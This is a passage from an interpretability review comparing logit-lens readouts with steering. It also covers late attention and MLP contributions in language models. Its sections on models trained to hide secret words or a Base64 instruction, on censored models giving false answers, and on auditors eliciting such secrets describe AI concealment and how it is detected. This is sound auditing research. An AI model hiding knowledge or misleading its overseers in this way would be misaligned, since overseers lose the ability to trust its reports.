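Information that is readable in a hidden state often also affects the model's output. In the J-space swaps, for example, the small readable part of a concept's vector had far more influence on which item Claude named than the large remainder did.

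Whether information counts as effective also depends on which part of a reply the test measures. A model that gives hints about a secret word has to use the word to choose the hints, so the word is effective even if the model never writes it.

### Function vectors

The main example of effective but unreadable information is the function vector, which makes a model perform a task as if the prompt had contained worked examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, April 2026) compares the effects of these vectors with what the logit lens can read.

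The study covers 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a noun's plural. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task has eight prompt templates, from "The opposite of hot is" to "antonym(hot) =". For each template and layer, the function vector is the difference between two average states at the last token:

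$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{bare}}\big]$$

The first average comes from 15 prompts that each include five worked examples, and the second comes from the same 15 inputs without examples. Nadaf then added $\alpha v_\ell$ to the state on new prompts without examples, with strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5, and kept the best combination of layer and strength.

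The lens score is the share of bare prompts on which the lens ranked the answer's first token in its top 10, at the best layer. Each method counted as successful on a task if it scored above 10 percent.

| Pairs of task and model | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lens succeeds** | 58 | 3 |
| **Lens fails** | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite mismatch, in which the lens could read answers that steering couldn't produce. The largest gap was for naming a word's first letter on Llama Instruct, where steering reached 96 percent and the lens 5 percent. For capitals on Llama Base, the figures were 88 and 6 percent.

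Nadaf reports that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model, but in the detailed results the lens did better in 12 of the 72 task-model pairs. Six of these come from a task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens score measures a choice between only two options. The other six are Spanish translation, capitalisation and word reversal on the two Mistral models.

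The count of three readable but unsteerable pairs also depends on using each task's best template. Averaged over all eight templates, steering accuracy is below 10 percent for eight of the pairs the lens could read.

#### Do the two scores measure comparable things?

The steering score comes from runs with the vector added, and the lens score from runs without it. On bare prompts, Llama Base named the right capital only 8 percent of the time, and after five examples, 84 percent. The lens could hardly have found the answer much more often than the model gave it, so the 82-point gap between the scores mostly reflects whether the model was doing the task.

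The scoring rules differ too. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, while the lens counts as correct only if it decodes the answer as the next token.

Applying the lens to the steered runs gives a fairer comparison. After Nadaf added the vector for capitals to Llama Base, the lens ranked the answer in its top 10 on at most 8 percent of prompts at any later layer. This is odd, because steering produced the right capital in 88 percent of cases, and the lens reading after the last layer is the model's own output. The most likely explanation is that the two scores measured different things, for example if the model usually wrote another token before the capital. The low reading therefore doesn't show that the answer stayed unreadable until the end.

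On Mistral Instruct, steering often made the answer readable. For the colours of objects, adding the vector raised the lens score from 1 percent to 92 percent. So a vector can be unreadable itself and still lead later layers to write a readable answer.

The most direct comparison measures readable and effective information in the same vector. Nadaf read each function vector with the logit lens and checked how many of its top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input in the task. The same vector is used for every input, so it can't identify the right answer for each one, but it could still give high scores to capital cities or past-tense verbs in general.

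Correct answers made up only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of these tokens on average, depending on the model. Even vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". This is better evidence of effective but unreadable information than the gaps of 82 and 91 points, because it doesn't depend on comparing different runs. The vector for first letters was a partial exception, since on Llama Base it mostly gave single characters, though not the correct ones.

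#### How an unreadable vector can produce an answer

A function vector could cause later layers to produce an answer without itself encoding any answer. Suppose a residual stream has three entries. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, the second holds an instruction to give the capital, and the third is the only one the unembedding reads. A positive third entry means "Paris" and a negative one means "Rome". A later gated neuron takes its gate score from the second entry and its up score from the first, and writes to the third.

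| Input | State before the MLP | Lens reading | MLP adds to the third entry | Lens reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, nothing added | (1, 0, 0) | Tie | 0 | Tie |
| France, with (0, 5, 0) added | (1, 5, 0) | Tie | 4.97 | "Paris" |
| Italy, with (0, 5, 0) added | (−1, 5, 0) | Tie | −4.97 | "Rome" |

The added vector has no component that the unembedding maps to logits, so the logit lens misses it, even though it leads to opposite answers for the two countries. The Jacobian lens would also miss it if France and Italy were equally common in the fitting text, because the opposite effects would cancel when averaged.

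Two results fit this account. Function vectors worked almost equally well with other phrasings of the same task. For antonyms on Llama Base, average accuracy was 74 percent both on the template that supplied the vector and on the other seven. The vectors also worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across models, which suggests they activate an existing ability.

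The timing also fits the idea that the vector holds an instruction, since later layers would need some depth to carry it out. In the study's main examples, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable at layers 28 to 32. Averaged over all tasks, the best steering layer was later, around 11 to 13 in the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models and 21 in the 42-layer Gemma models. Where Nadaf could measure both steering and readability, the median gap was 12 layers. But the logit lens often reads early layers badly, so a gap would be likely even if the vector held the answer in another form.

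The study doesn't identify which components carry out the instruction. A function vector could also work by changing where attention heads look.

#### What stronger readouts recovered

To test whether the answers were present in another form, Nadaf used a restricted tuned lens. Its map for each layer multiplies every entry of the state by its own constant and adds another:

$$T_\ell(h)=(1+\delta_\ell)\odot h+b_\ell$$

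The check started from a slightly larger set of 14 steerable but unreadable pairs. The map made only one of them readable, first letters on Llama Instruct, where the lens score rose from 5 to 13 percent.

A diagonal map can rescale entries but can't move information between them. If the model kept the city in the first entry of the toy stream and the unembedding read only the third, no diagonal map could recover it. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues could, because it uses a full matrix. Since a diagonal map is a weaker decoder, its failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, though Nadaf argues that the restriction makes the failure more telling. The 13 remaining gaps rule out a simple difference in scale or offset, but they don't rule out a rotation.

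Nadaf trained a more flexible decoder, a small two-layer network, on the states from bare prompts and tested it on inputs it hadn't seen. Nadaf also trained a control network on the same states with shuffled answers. The decoder recovered answers in 5 of the 10 unreadable pairs. For first letters on Gemma Instruct, it had the right answer in its top 10 on 91 percent of test prompts, compared with 35 percent for the control and 8 percent for the logit lens. Nadaf concludes that the states encode these answers nonlinearly, but didn't test a full linear map, so a rotation could also explain the result.

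The five remaining pairs don't establish that the information is absent. Three of them involve object colours, and the task has only about eight, so a network can score well by always ranking common colours in its top 10. The control did at least as well as the real network, so the test couldn't show whether the states contained each object's colour.

### An injected concept that the model denies

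The lens can also read an answer that the model doesn't give. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct could detect a concept they had added to its earlier states. They made steering vectors for nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming, then added one at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation.

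A transformer caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, so traces of the vector remained after the researchers stopped adding it. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, started its reply with "The answer is", and measured the probability of "yes". The text of the first exchange was fixed, so its wording couldn't reveal the injection.

With the default prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Detecting such a small change by sampling would take tens of thousands of replies. In the logit lens, runs with and without the injection began to differ at about layer 48 of 64. The difference was largest at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. It then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the signal as emerging in middle layers, but layers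 48 to 62 are all in the last quarter of the model.

The lens also showed which concept they had injected. In a separate test, the model chose from a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order. The researchers measured how closely the choice $Y$ followed the injected concept $X$ with mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measure is zero if the choice is unrelated to the concept and 3.17 bits if the choice is always right. With the best of 24 prompts, the readings at layer 62 gave 1.66 bits. They were right almost every time for programming but never for cats or bread. The model had to answer with a digit, so making the word "programming" more likely wouldn't have been enough to produce the right answer.

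#### Why the signal disappears

The prompt strongly affects whether the signal reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of a paper on introspection. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. The model can therefore use the information, but with the default prompt something else probably outweighs it.

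The signal may fade because of a late mechanism that favours denial, like the gate features that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in a Gemma model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't look for these features in Qwen or intervene on the layers where the signal fades. They suggest the cause could be post-training, patterns learned in pretraining, or a cautious default on unfamiliar questions. A reading near 100 percent at layer 60 also doesn't establish that the model will answer "yes", because it doesn't include the effects of the last layers.

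It is less certain that the signal amounts to detection. Injection barely changed answers to factual questions with a clear yes or no, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the answer by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several prompts, the shift on these questions was larger than on questions about introspection.

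*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found a similar rise and late fall in two larger models. It argues that such readings show the injected vector still has effects, not that the model recognises it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

The same late drop occurred in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy in Llama from 75 to 38 percent. The same prompt can therefore bring out the signal in one model and hide it in another.

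### Words that a model was trained to withhold

Models trained to keep a secret allow a more practical test, because the researchers know the right answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about its own secret word but never wrote it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model had to infer it from the hints in those conversations.

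The researchers read layer 32 of 42 while the model gave hints, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply, and excluded any token the model had written. They compared this with methods that need no access to the model's internal states.

| Method | Models whose secret it found at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
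| Starting the reply with "My secret word is", before the game | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

The lens did better than asking the model, but another model could usually guess the word from the hints alone. The 75 percent figure is also based on five guesses per reply, while the other methods had one.

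In a larger and stricter test of the lens readings later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*) gave a small language model, the auditor, a conversation and asked it to guess the secret a model was hiding, with or without the top lens tokens. Some models hid a word, others hid knowledge of the user's gender, and one followed an instruction encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, without revealing it. For that last model, the score measures how close the auditor's best guess came to the instruction's meaning.

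| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 42.1% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| Ordinary conversation and lens tokens | 84.0% | 68.2% | 18.5 |
| The same, with lens tokens from the original model | 19.4% | 51.5% | 13.3 |
| Direct question about the secret | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| Direct question and lens tokens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4 |
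| Direct question, with the reply started for the model | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |

In ordinary conversations, the lens doubled the auditor's success at guessing secret words. Tokens from the original model, which had no secret, made the guesses worse, so the gain came from what the fine-tuned model had learned. The lens also helped the auditor guess gender, where random guesses would be right half the time.

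The lens barely helped when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without retrieving the word, but needs it to write a hint. A lens reads only the current hidden states, so it can't reveal knowledge that is stored in the weights but that the model isn't using.

For the encoded instruction, the problem was partly the choice of readout. In ordinary conversations, the lens tokens lowered the auditor's score, but the score rose to 48.8 when the researchers compared the same states with the model's input embeddings instead of its unembedding. The states at the encoded text held information about the instruction, but the unembedding, which is used to predict the next token, was a poor way to find it.

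Writing the start of the model's reply revealed the gender and the instruction far more often than the logit lens did. This method needs no access to hidden states, so the lens was rarely the best way to learn the secret from these models.

#### How far these results carry over

Training a model on one narrow secret can make the secret unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues found that training without unrelated conversations biased the model's states towards the secret word and made the lens unrealistically effective. They then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. The first study trained its models only on the guessing game, so its lens figures may be too high for the same reason.

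Models can also withhold information that no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Prompting without the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data were among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, but none eliminated the false ones. A censored fact usually takes more than one token to state, which would make it harder to find with the logit lens than a single secret word.

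A language model trained to describe another model's hidden states can avoid the single-token limit. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models to answer questions about hidden states in ordinary language. On all four practical tasks, including finding a secret word, the best of them matched or exceeded the other methods that read internal states.

But training can also make the model that reads the states miss information in them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that activation oracles became worse at naming a hidden word after being trained on states from models that were hiding it. An oracle without this extra training could still recover the word from the same kind of states.

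## Evidence on late attention and late MLPs

When a late hidden state contains several plausible answers, some layer still has to raise the logit of one above the others. Whether attention or MLP layers do this depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Direct attribution measures only what a layer's own output adds to a logit, while removing the layer also measures its effects through later layers.

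The difference between removal and direct attribution matters most for attention. Removing an attention layer also deprives later MLPs of information from the rest of the prompt. The measured effect of removing attention includes this loss, while direct attribution credits the MLPs that use the information.

### Copying a name

The best-known case in which attention supplies the answer is indirect object identification. In this task, which Gupta and colleagues also used, the model has to name Mary as the person to whom John gives a drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

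The researchers used path patching to find the heads that act on the output. Path patching replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. On the route from each head to the logits, they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads had a large positive effect, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting layers from 0).

These "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by computing what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other late heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

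The name movers would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and another group of heads then steers the name movers' attention away from it. Some attention heads therefore select the name, while others copy it to the output. A search for direct contributions to the output finds only the heads that do the copying.

The study provides less evidence about MLPs. Its path patching blocks routes through other heads but not through MLPs, so a head's "direct" effect includes any effect its output has through later MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer left the model able to do the task, but removing all 11 did not. The remaining MLPs may compensate when one is removed, or the model may be unable to process text at all with only one of its 12 MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the question to later work.

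### Retrieving a fact

To complete a prompt such as "The capital of France is", a model needs information that isn't in the text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions to find out when this information reaches the prediction. They found that information arrives at two critical points, first from the words that state the relation ("capital of") and later from the subject ("France"). Attention heads at the last position usually extract the answer from the subject, and many of these heads store mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights.

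Several heads can together select an answer that none of them identifies alone. *Summing Up the Facts* describes "subject heads", which attend to a person's name and extract facts about the person, relevant or not. It also describes "relation heads", which attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of many sports. In an invented example, a subject head adds 2 to the logits of both "basketball" and "Chicago", and a relation head adds 2 to those of both "basketball" and "tennis". "Basketball" then leads by 2, although each head alone leaves it tied with another token.

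Some attention heads promote the subject of the question rather than the answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studies country capitals in GPT-2 small and describes two heads, in layers 9 and 10, that attend mainly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points towards the country's own token, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. Another component must then convert the country into its capital, though the paper finds signs that part of this conversion happens inside a head.

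Removing a head that carries "France" could damage the answer as much as removing one that carries "Paris". Telling them apart requires projecting their outputs onto both tokens. The claim that attention delivers facts is therefore less exact than the claim that it delivers names.

### Comparing two years

Late MLPs have a larger direct role when a model has to compare numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. With $Y$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of end year $y$, they scored the model by

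$$\sum_{y>Y}p_y-\sum_{y\le Y}p_y$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the model averaged 0.817.

The researchers again used path patching, replacing components' outputs with those from sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, which include many wrong answers. The researchers patched only each component's direct route to the logits, leaving what later layers received from it unchanged. This defines a direct effect more strictly than the study of names did, because it excludes what later MLPs do with a head's output.

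The MLPs in the last four layers, 8 to 11, were the most important direct contributors, along with one head in layer 9. Heads in layers 5 to 9 passed the start year from earlier in the sentence to these MLPs.

Under the logit lens, the two attention heads that Hanna and colleagues display raise the start year itself above every other token in the vocabulary. The start year is a wrong answer, because the war must end in a later year. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which limits the length of the war that the model predicts.

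The score was 0.727, or 89.5 percent of the original, when only the routes in this circuit received the real year, and −0.366 when only the rest of the model did. Other circuits of similar size performed very poorly if they shared no heads or no MLPs with this one. MLPs make most of the direct contribution to the greater-than task, but the model also needs attention heads.

### Early attention in Qwen models

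More recent work has repeated some of these tests on other models, mostly by removing attention. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and measured the right name's lead over the wrong one.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the most important head | Lead before removal | Loss from removing that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
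| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in the first layer. Removing all heads in that layer reduced accuracy on factual questions by 97 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

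Venkatesh attributes the concentration to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set of keys and values serves six heads, so removing one set disables half the layer's heads. In Pythia, every head has its own set. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

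A head in the first layer is unlikely to deliver the answer the way a name mover does. First-layer attention is essential for both tracking names and recalling capitals, two tasks with little in common, which suggests that removing it damages how the model processes any prompt. The controls removed heads in later layers, so they don't rule this out. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after removing first-layer attention would be a better test.

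*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recalling a fact at the last token of the subject, such as "France". Earlier work on other models had located factual associations mainly in MLPs. Because the finding concerns the subject token, it leaves open which late layers produce the answer, "Paris", at the position where the model writes it.

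None of this work directly compares late attention with late MLPs. The study of retrieval heads by Gupta and colleagues confirms that heads promote the right name in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although other components often hide the effect of removing those heads.

### Forbidden words

The most detailed recent comparison uses an instruction that models often break. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without using "Paris".

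The instruction to avoid a word failed more often when the model was more likely to produce that word without the instruction. When that probability was below 0.2, the forbidden word still appeared in 5 percent of samples. When it was at least 0.8, the word appeared in 44 percent. Rana compared successes and failures within the the higher-probability group, counting a case as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word.

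In the logit lens, the word's probability was almost zero before layer 22 (of 28, numbered from 0). Without the instruction, it then rose to about 0.93 in both successes and failures. With the instruction, it reached 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

Direct attribution in the last layer, with the instruction in place, gave these contributions to the forbidden word's logit:

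| Outcome | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the word (465 prompts) | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| The model uses the word (438 prompts) | −0.8 | +12.4 |

The MLP promotes the forbidden word even when the model avoids it. When the model fails to avoid the word, the MLP adds 2.8 logits more than when it succeeds, and attention subtracts 0.4 logits less. Without the instruction, the contributions in the two groups were nearly identical, so the difference is related to how the model handles the instruction.

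These are shares of one token's logit, not of its lead over the best alternative, so they don't measure how much of the MLP's 12.4-logit contribution affected the choice of token.

#### What the patching adds

Rana also took the residual state at the last position from a run without the instruction and inserted it into a run with the instruction, one layer at a time. In successes, this raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

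Replacing the state after layer 27, the last layer, gives the output of the run without the instruction, so the value there, 0.38, is the whole effect of the instruction in these successes. It can't be used to locate the effect in particular layers.

The smaller value at layer 25 is more informative. After that replacement, the last position contains no information about the instruction, yet the final two layers still suppress the word almost fully. Their MLPs have no access to the instruction, which is at earlier positions. Attention in those layers must therefore bring the instruction's effect to the last position, even though it contributes little directly to the forbidden word.

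This seems to conflict with Rana's finding that replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. But the other layers still carried the instruction in that test, so they may have made up for the replaced one. Rana did not replace MLP outputs separately, so the experiments don't show how much of the suppression passes through the MLPs.

In failures, inserting the state from the run without the instruction lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. The patched sample included equal numbers of examples from each level of initial probability. In failures where the model was initially unlikely to use the word, naming it in the instruction made it more likely to appear.

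A head's attention weights wouldn't have revealed any of this, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The code for the first version applied the final norm twice at the last layer and reused altered states between patching runs, so Rana corrected it and repeated every experiment.

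### Correct counts that lose at the end

Late layers can also work against a correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers fairly evenly.

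The models did represent the letters. The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states and tested them on held-out words. At the last token of the word, the probes predicted the correct count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B produces its answer, accuracy was always below 80 percent. Some of the information is therefore lost before the final layers act.

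Datta and colleagues used the logit lens before and after each late component to find where the rest loses influence. Each time, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's eventual answer. They treated an increase in this gap as suppression of the correct count.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
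| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The last MLP accounts for nearly all of the increase in Llama, while in Qwen attention contributes as much as the last MLP. According to the paper, Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30 percentage points, which is more than these components contribute in total.

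The averages come from about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. The wrong answer must finish ahead on these prompts, so if the candidates are close in the middle layers, the gap has to grow after that. A growing gap also doesn't require a component that targets the correct count. If there are only two candidates and the wrong one leads by one logit, the gap between their probabilities is 46 percentage points. Doubling both logits increases it to 76 points without changing what either candidate represents.

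Patching gives some separate evidence from prompts where the model preferred the right count. The researchers copied activations from these prompts into runs on altered prompts with a different count. Copying the output of one head, which they place in Qwen's last layer, made the original count less likely, by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the runs. That head appears to make the right count less likely even when the model gets it right.

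Larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar lens patterns. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether removing the suppressing components would improve the models' counting. Such a test would show whether these components cause the errors or mainly sharpen an existing preference.

### Removing every later layer of one kind

The experiments above examine particular tasks. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, instead removed all attention outputs, or all MLP outputs, from a chosen layer to the end of Pythia-410M. They then checked how this affected the token the intact model had ranked first. The results below are for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

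| First layer removed (of 0–23) | Token's rank without attention | Token's rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

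Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of token depends more directly on MLPs than on attention. In this table, that holds when removal begins very early. But when removal begins between layers 10 and 16, removing attention moves the original token further from first place than removing MLPs does. By layer 20, the two removals differ by one rank. The evidence doesn't support the view that late MLPs are more important than late attention for choosing the top token.

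Late MLPs affect confidence much more than late attention does. Removing the MLPs from layer 12 onwards changes the entropy of the prediction by 5.03, compared with 0.56 for attention, yet the original top token only falls to second place. Depending on the layer where removal starts, the prediction becomes too spread out or too concentrated. Where it becomes too concentrated, the MLPs must normally lower the model's confidence, as entropy neurons do.

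The final norm may explain part of this pattern, because replacing many outputs with zero can change the length of the final vector. The researchers did not repeat the test with the norm's divisor held fixed.

In another experiment, they removed attention at every position except the last one and read the model's prediction at an earlier word, "symbolic". The entropy of that prediction changed by 2.37 when removal began at layer 12, by 1.43 at layer 16 and by 0.15 at layer 20. Attention therefore still affected the prediction well into the second half of the model.

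The study shows results for only two prompts on one model. According to Nishikawa and colleagues' summary, earlier layer-removal studies also found that removing upper attention layers sometimes had surprisingly little effect, while changes to MLPs were often more damaging. Those studies measured performance over whole tasks, which can hide differences between tokens.

#### A constant that a layer supplies

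Removing a layer can also break a model for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits each layer's attention output into subcomponents and traces them on one prompt, where the model should predict the symbol ">". Removing all but one of the traced subcomponents in layer 3 lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction.

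The paper suggests that this subcomponent acts like a constant bias that later layers need to keep activations at their usual size. Layer 2 has a similar subcomponent, but its other subcomponents also matter. When they were removed and only that one was kept, the probability fell below 0.001 under adversarially chosen ablations. Removing the whole output of either layer would make that layer look essential, although layer 3 contributes little that is specific to this prompt.

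### Two small specialised models

Models trained on a single task are easier to analyse in full. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, studied how a two-layer transformer classifies elliptic curves. From a list of 128 numbers derived from a curve, the model predicts whether the curve has rank 0, which means finitely many rational points, or rank 1, which means infinitely many. It is right on more than 98 percent of curves in each class.

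By direct attribution, the last MLP contributes the most to the difference between the two classes. Averaged over 50 trained models, its contribution is 3.2 times that of the first MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head. The comparison with one head overstates the contrast a little, since the model has eight heads and their contributions could add up. But Konda also reports that all the heads together account for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits.

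Twenty of the last MLP's 512 neurons contain almost all the information needed to separate rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves. Their combined contribution towards rank 0 averages 9.71 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves, so the model indicates rank 1 mostly by leaving out this contribution.

The size of a neuron's output weight is a poor guide to its role here. A score based on the five neurons with the largest weights towards either class separated the classes no better than chance. Their contributions were large but didn't vary between curves in a way that helped separate the classes.

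Attention is still necessary in this model because the prediction comes from a special token at the start, and only attention can bring the curve's numbers to that token. Konda didn't compare removing attention with removing MLPs, so the result covers only direct contributions.

#### Sudoku

In a model trained to solve Sudoku, late attention and late MLPs both affect the output directly. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer that fills in 98.4 percent of cells correctly. Its vocabulary has a token for each combination of cell and digit, so the model chooses the cell and the digit together.

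Heads in the middle layers help choose the digit. Many attend to particular rows, columns or boxes. Such a head lowers the logits for placing a digit in its region if the digit already appears there, and raises them if it doesn't. Replacing the output of one such head with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in its region by 0.94 to 1.69, depending on the head. In comparable regions that the head didn't specialise in, those logits fell slightly.

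The last MLP helps choose which cell to fill. It has 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one legal digit left. Before this MLP acts, the correct digit already ranks first among that cell's nine tokens in 98.77 percent of cases. The neuron raises the scores of all nine tokens by nearly the same amount, which keeps the digits in order but moves them ahead of the tokens for other cells.

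To test this, the researchers took boards where two cells each had one legal digit left, and removed the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct token for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other cell's token rose by 0.66. The model had given the two cells roughly equal probability, so the removal switched its answer from one cell to the other.

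Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated from the output weights that one of these neurons gives an average direct boost of 3.00 logits, apparently for one unit of activation. The neurons' average activation rises by more than 3 when their cell has only one legal digit, so this figure is compatible with the 11.4 logits lost in the removal test, even though there is no later layer to explain the difference.

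### Does attention select while MLPs refine?

Nishikawa and colleagues interpret their results to mean that attention steers the model towards one answer, and MLPs then refine and stabilise the prediction. If so, removing late MLPs should often change the model's confidence but seldom its answer. Their table roughly fits this pattern from layer 10 onwards. The study of names also partly fits their interpretation, because attention heads both identify the right name and copy it.

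The Sudoku model and the greater-than circuit both contradict the general claim. Removing one or two neurons in the Sudoku model's last MLP changes which cell it fills. In the greater-than circuit, attention heads supply "32" and MLPs turn that into a preference for 33 and above, which is a new answer rather than a more confident version of the old one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that late MLP features in a Gemma model can also keep a competing answer from replacing the default one.

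Refinement is also hard to distinguish from selection when two answers have similar logits. If one token leads another by half a logit, an MLP that adds one logit to the second token reverses the ranking. If the lead were five logits, the same addition would only reduce the model's confidence. A component could therefore refine the prediction on one prompt and select the answer on another, even though it works the same way on both.

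Only attention can move information from the rest of the prompt to the last position. Whether attention or MLPs then write the answer may depend on whether the prompt already contains it. Attention heads can copy a name from the prompt, and Gao and Gao found heads in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B that copy labels from earlier examples. In tasks where the answer is a later year or the rank of a curve, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and MLPs make the largest direct contributions.

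Factual recall doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because some attention heads store facts in their weights. The forbidden-word results are also ambiguous, since attention brings in the instruction but the MLP contribution changes most with the outcome. No study has varied whether the answer is in the prompt while keeping the model and the measure the same. Such a study could measure how much each component contributes to the same logit difference in every task, then replace late attention and late MLP outputs with averages from matched prompts.

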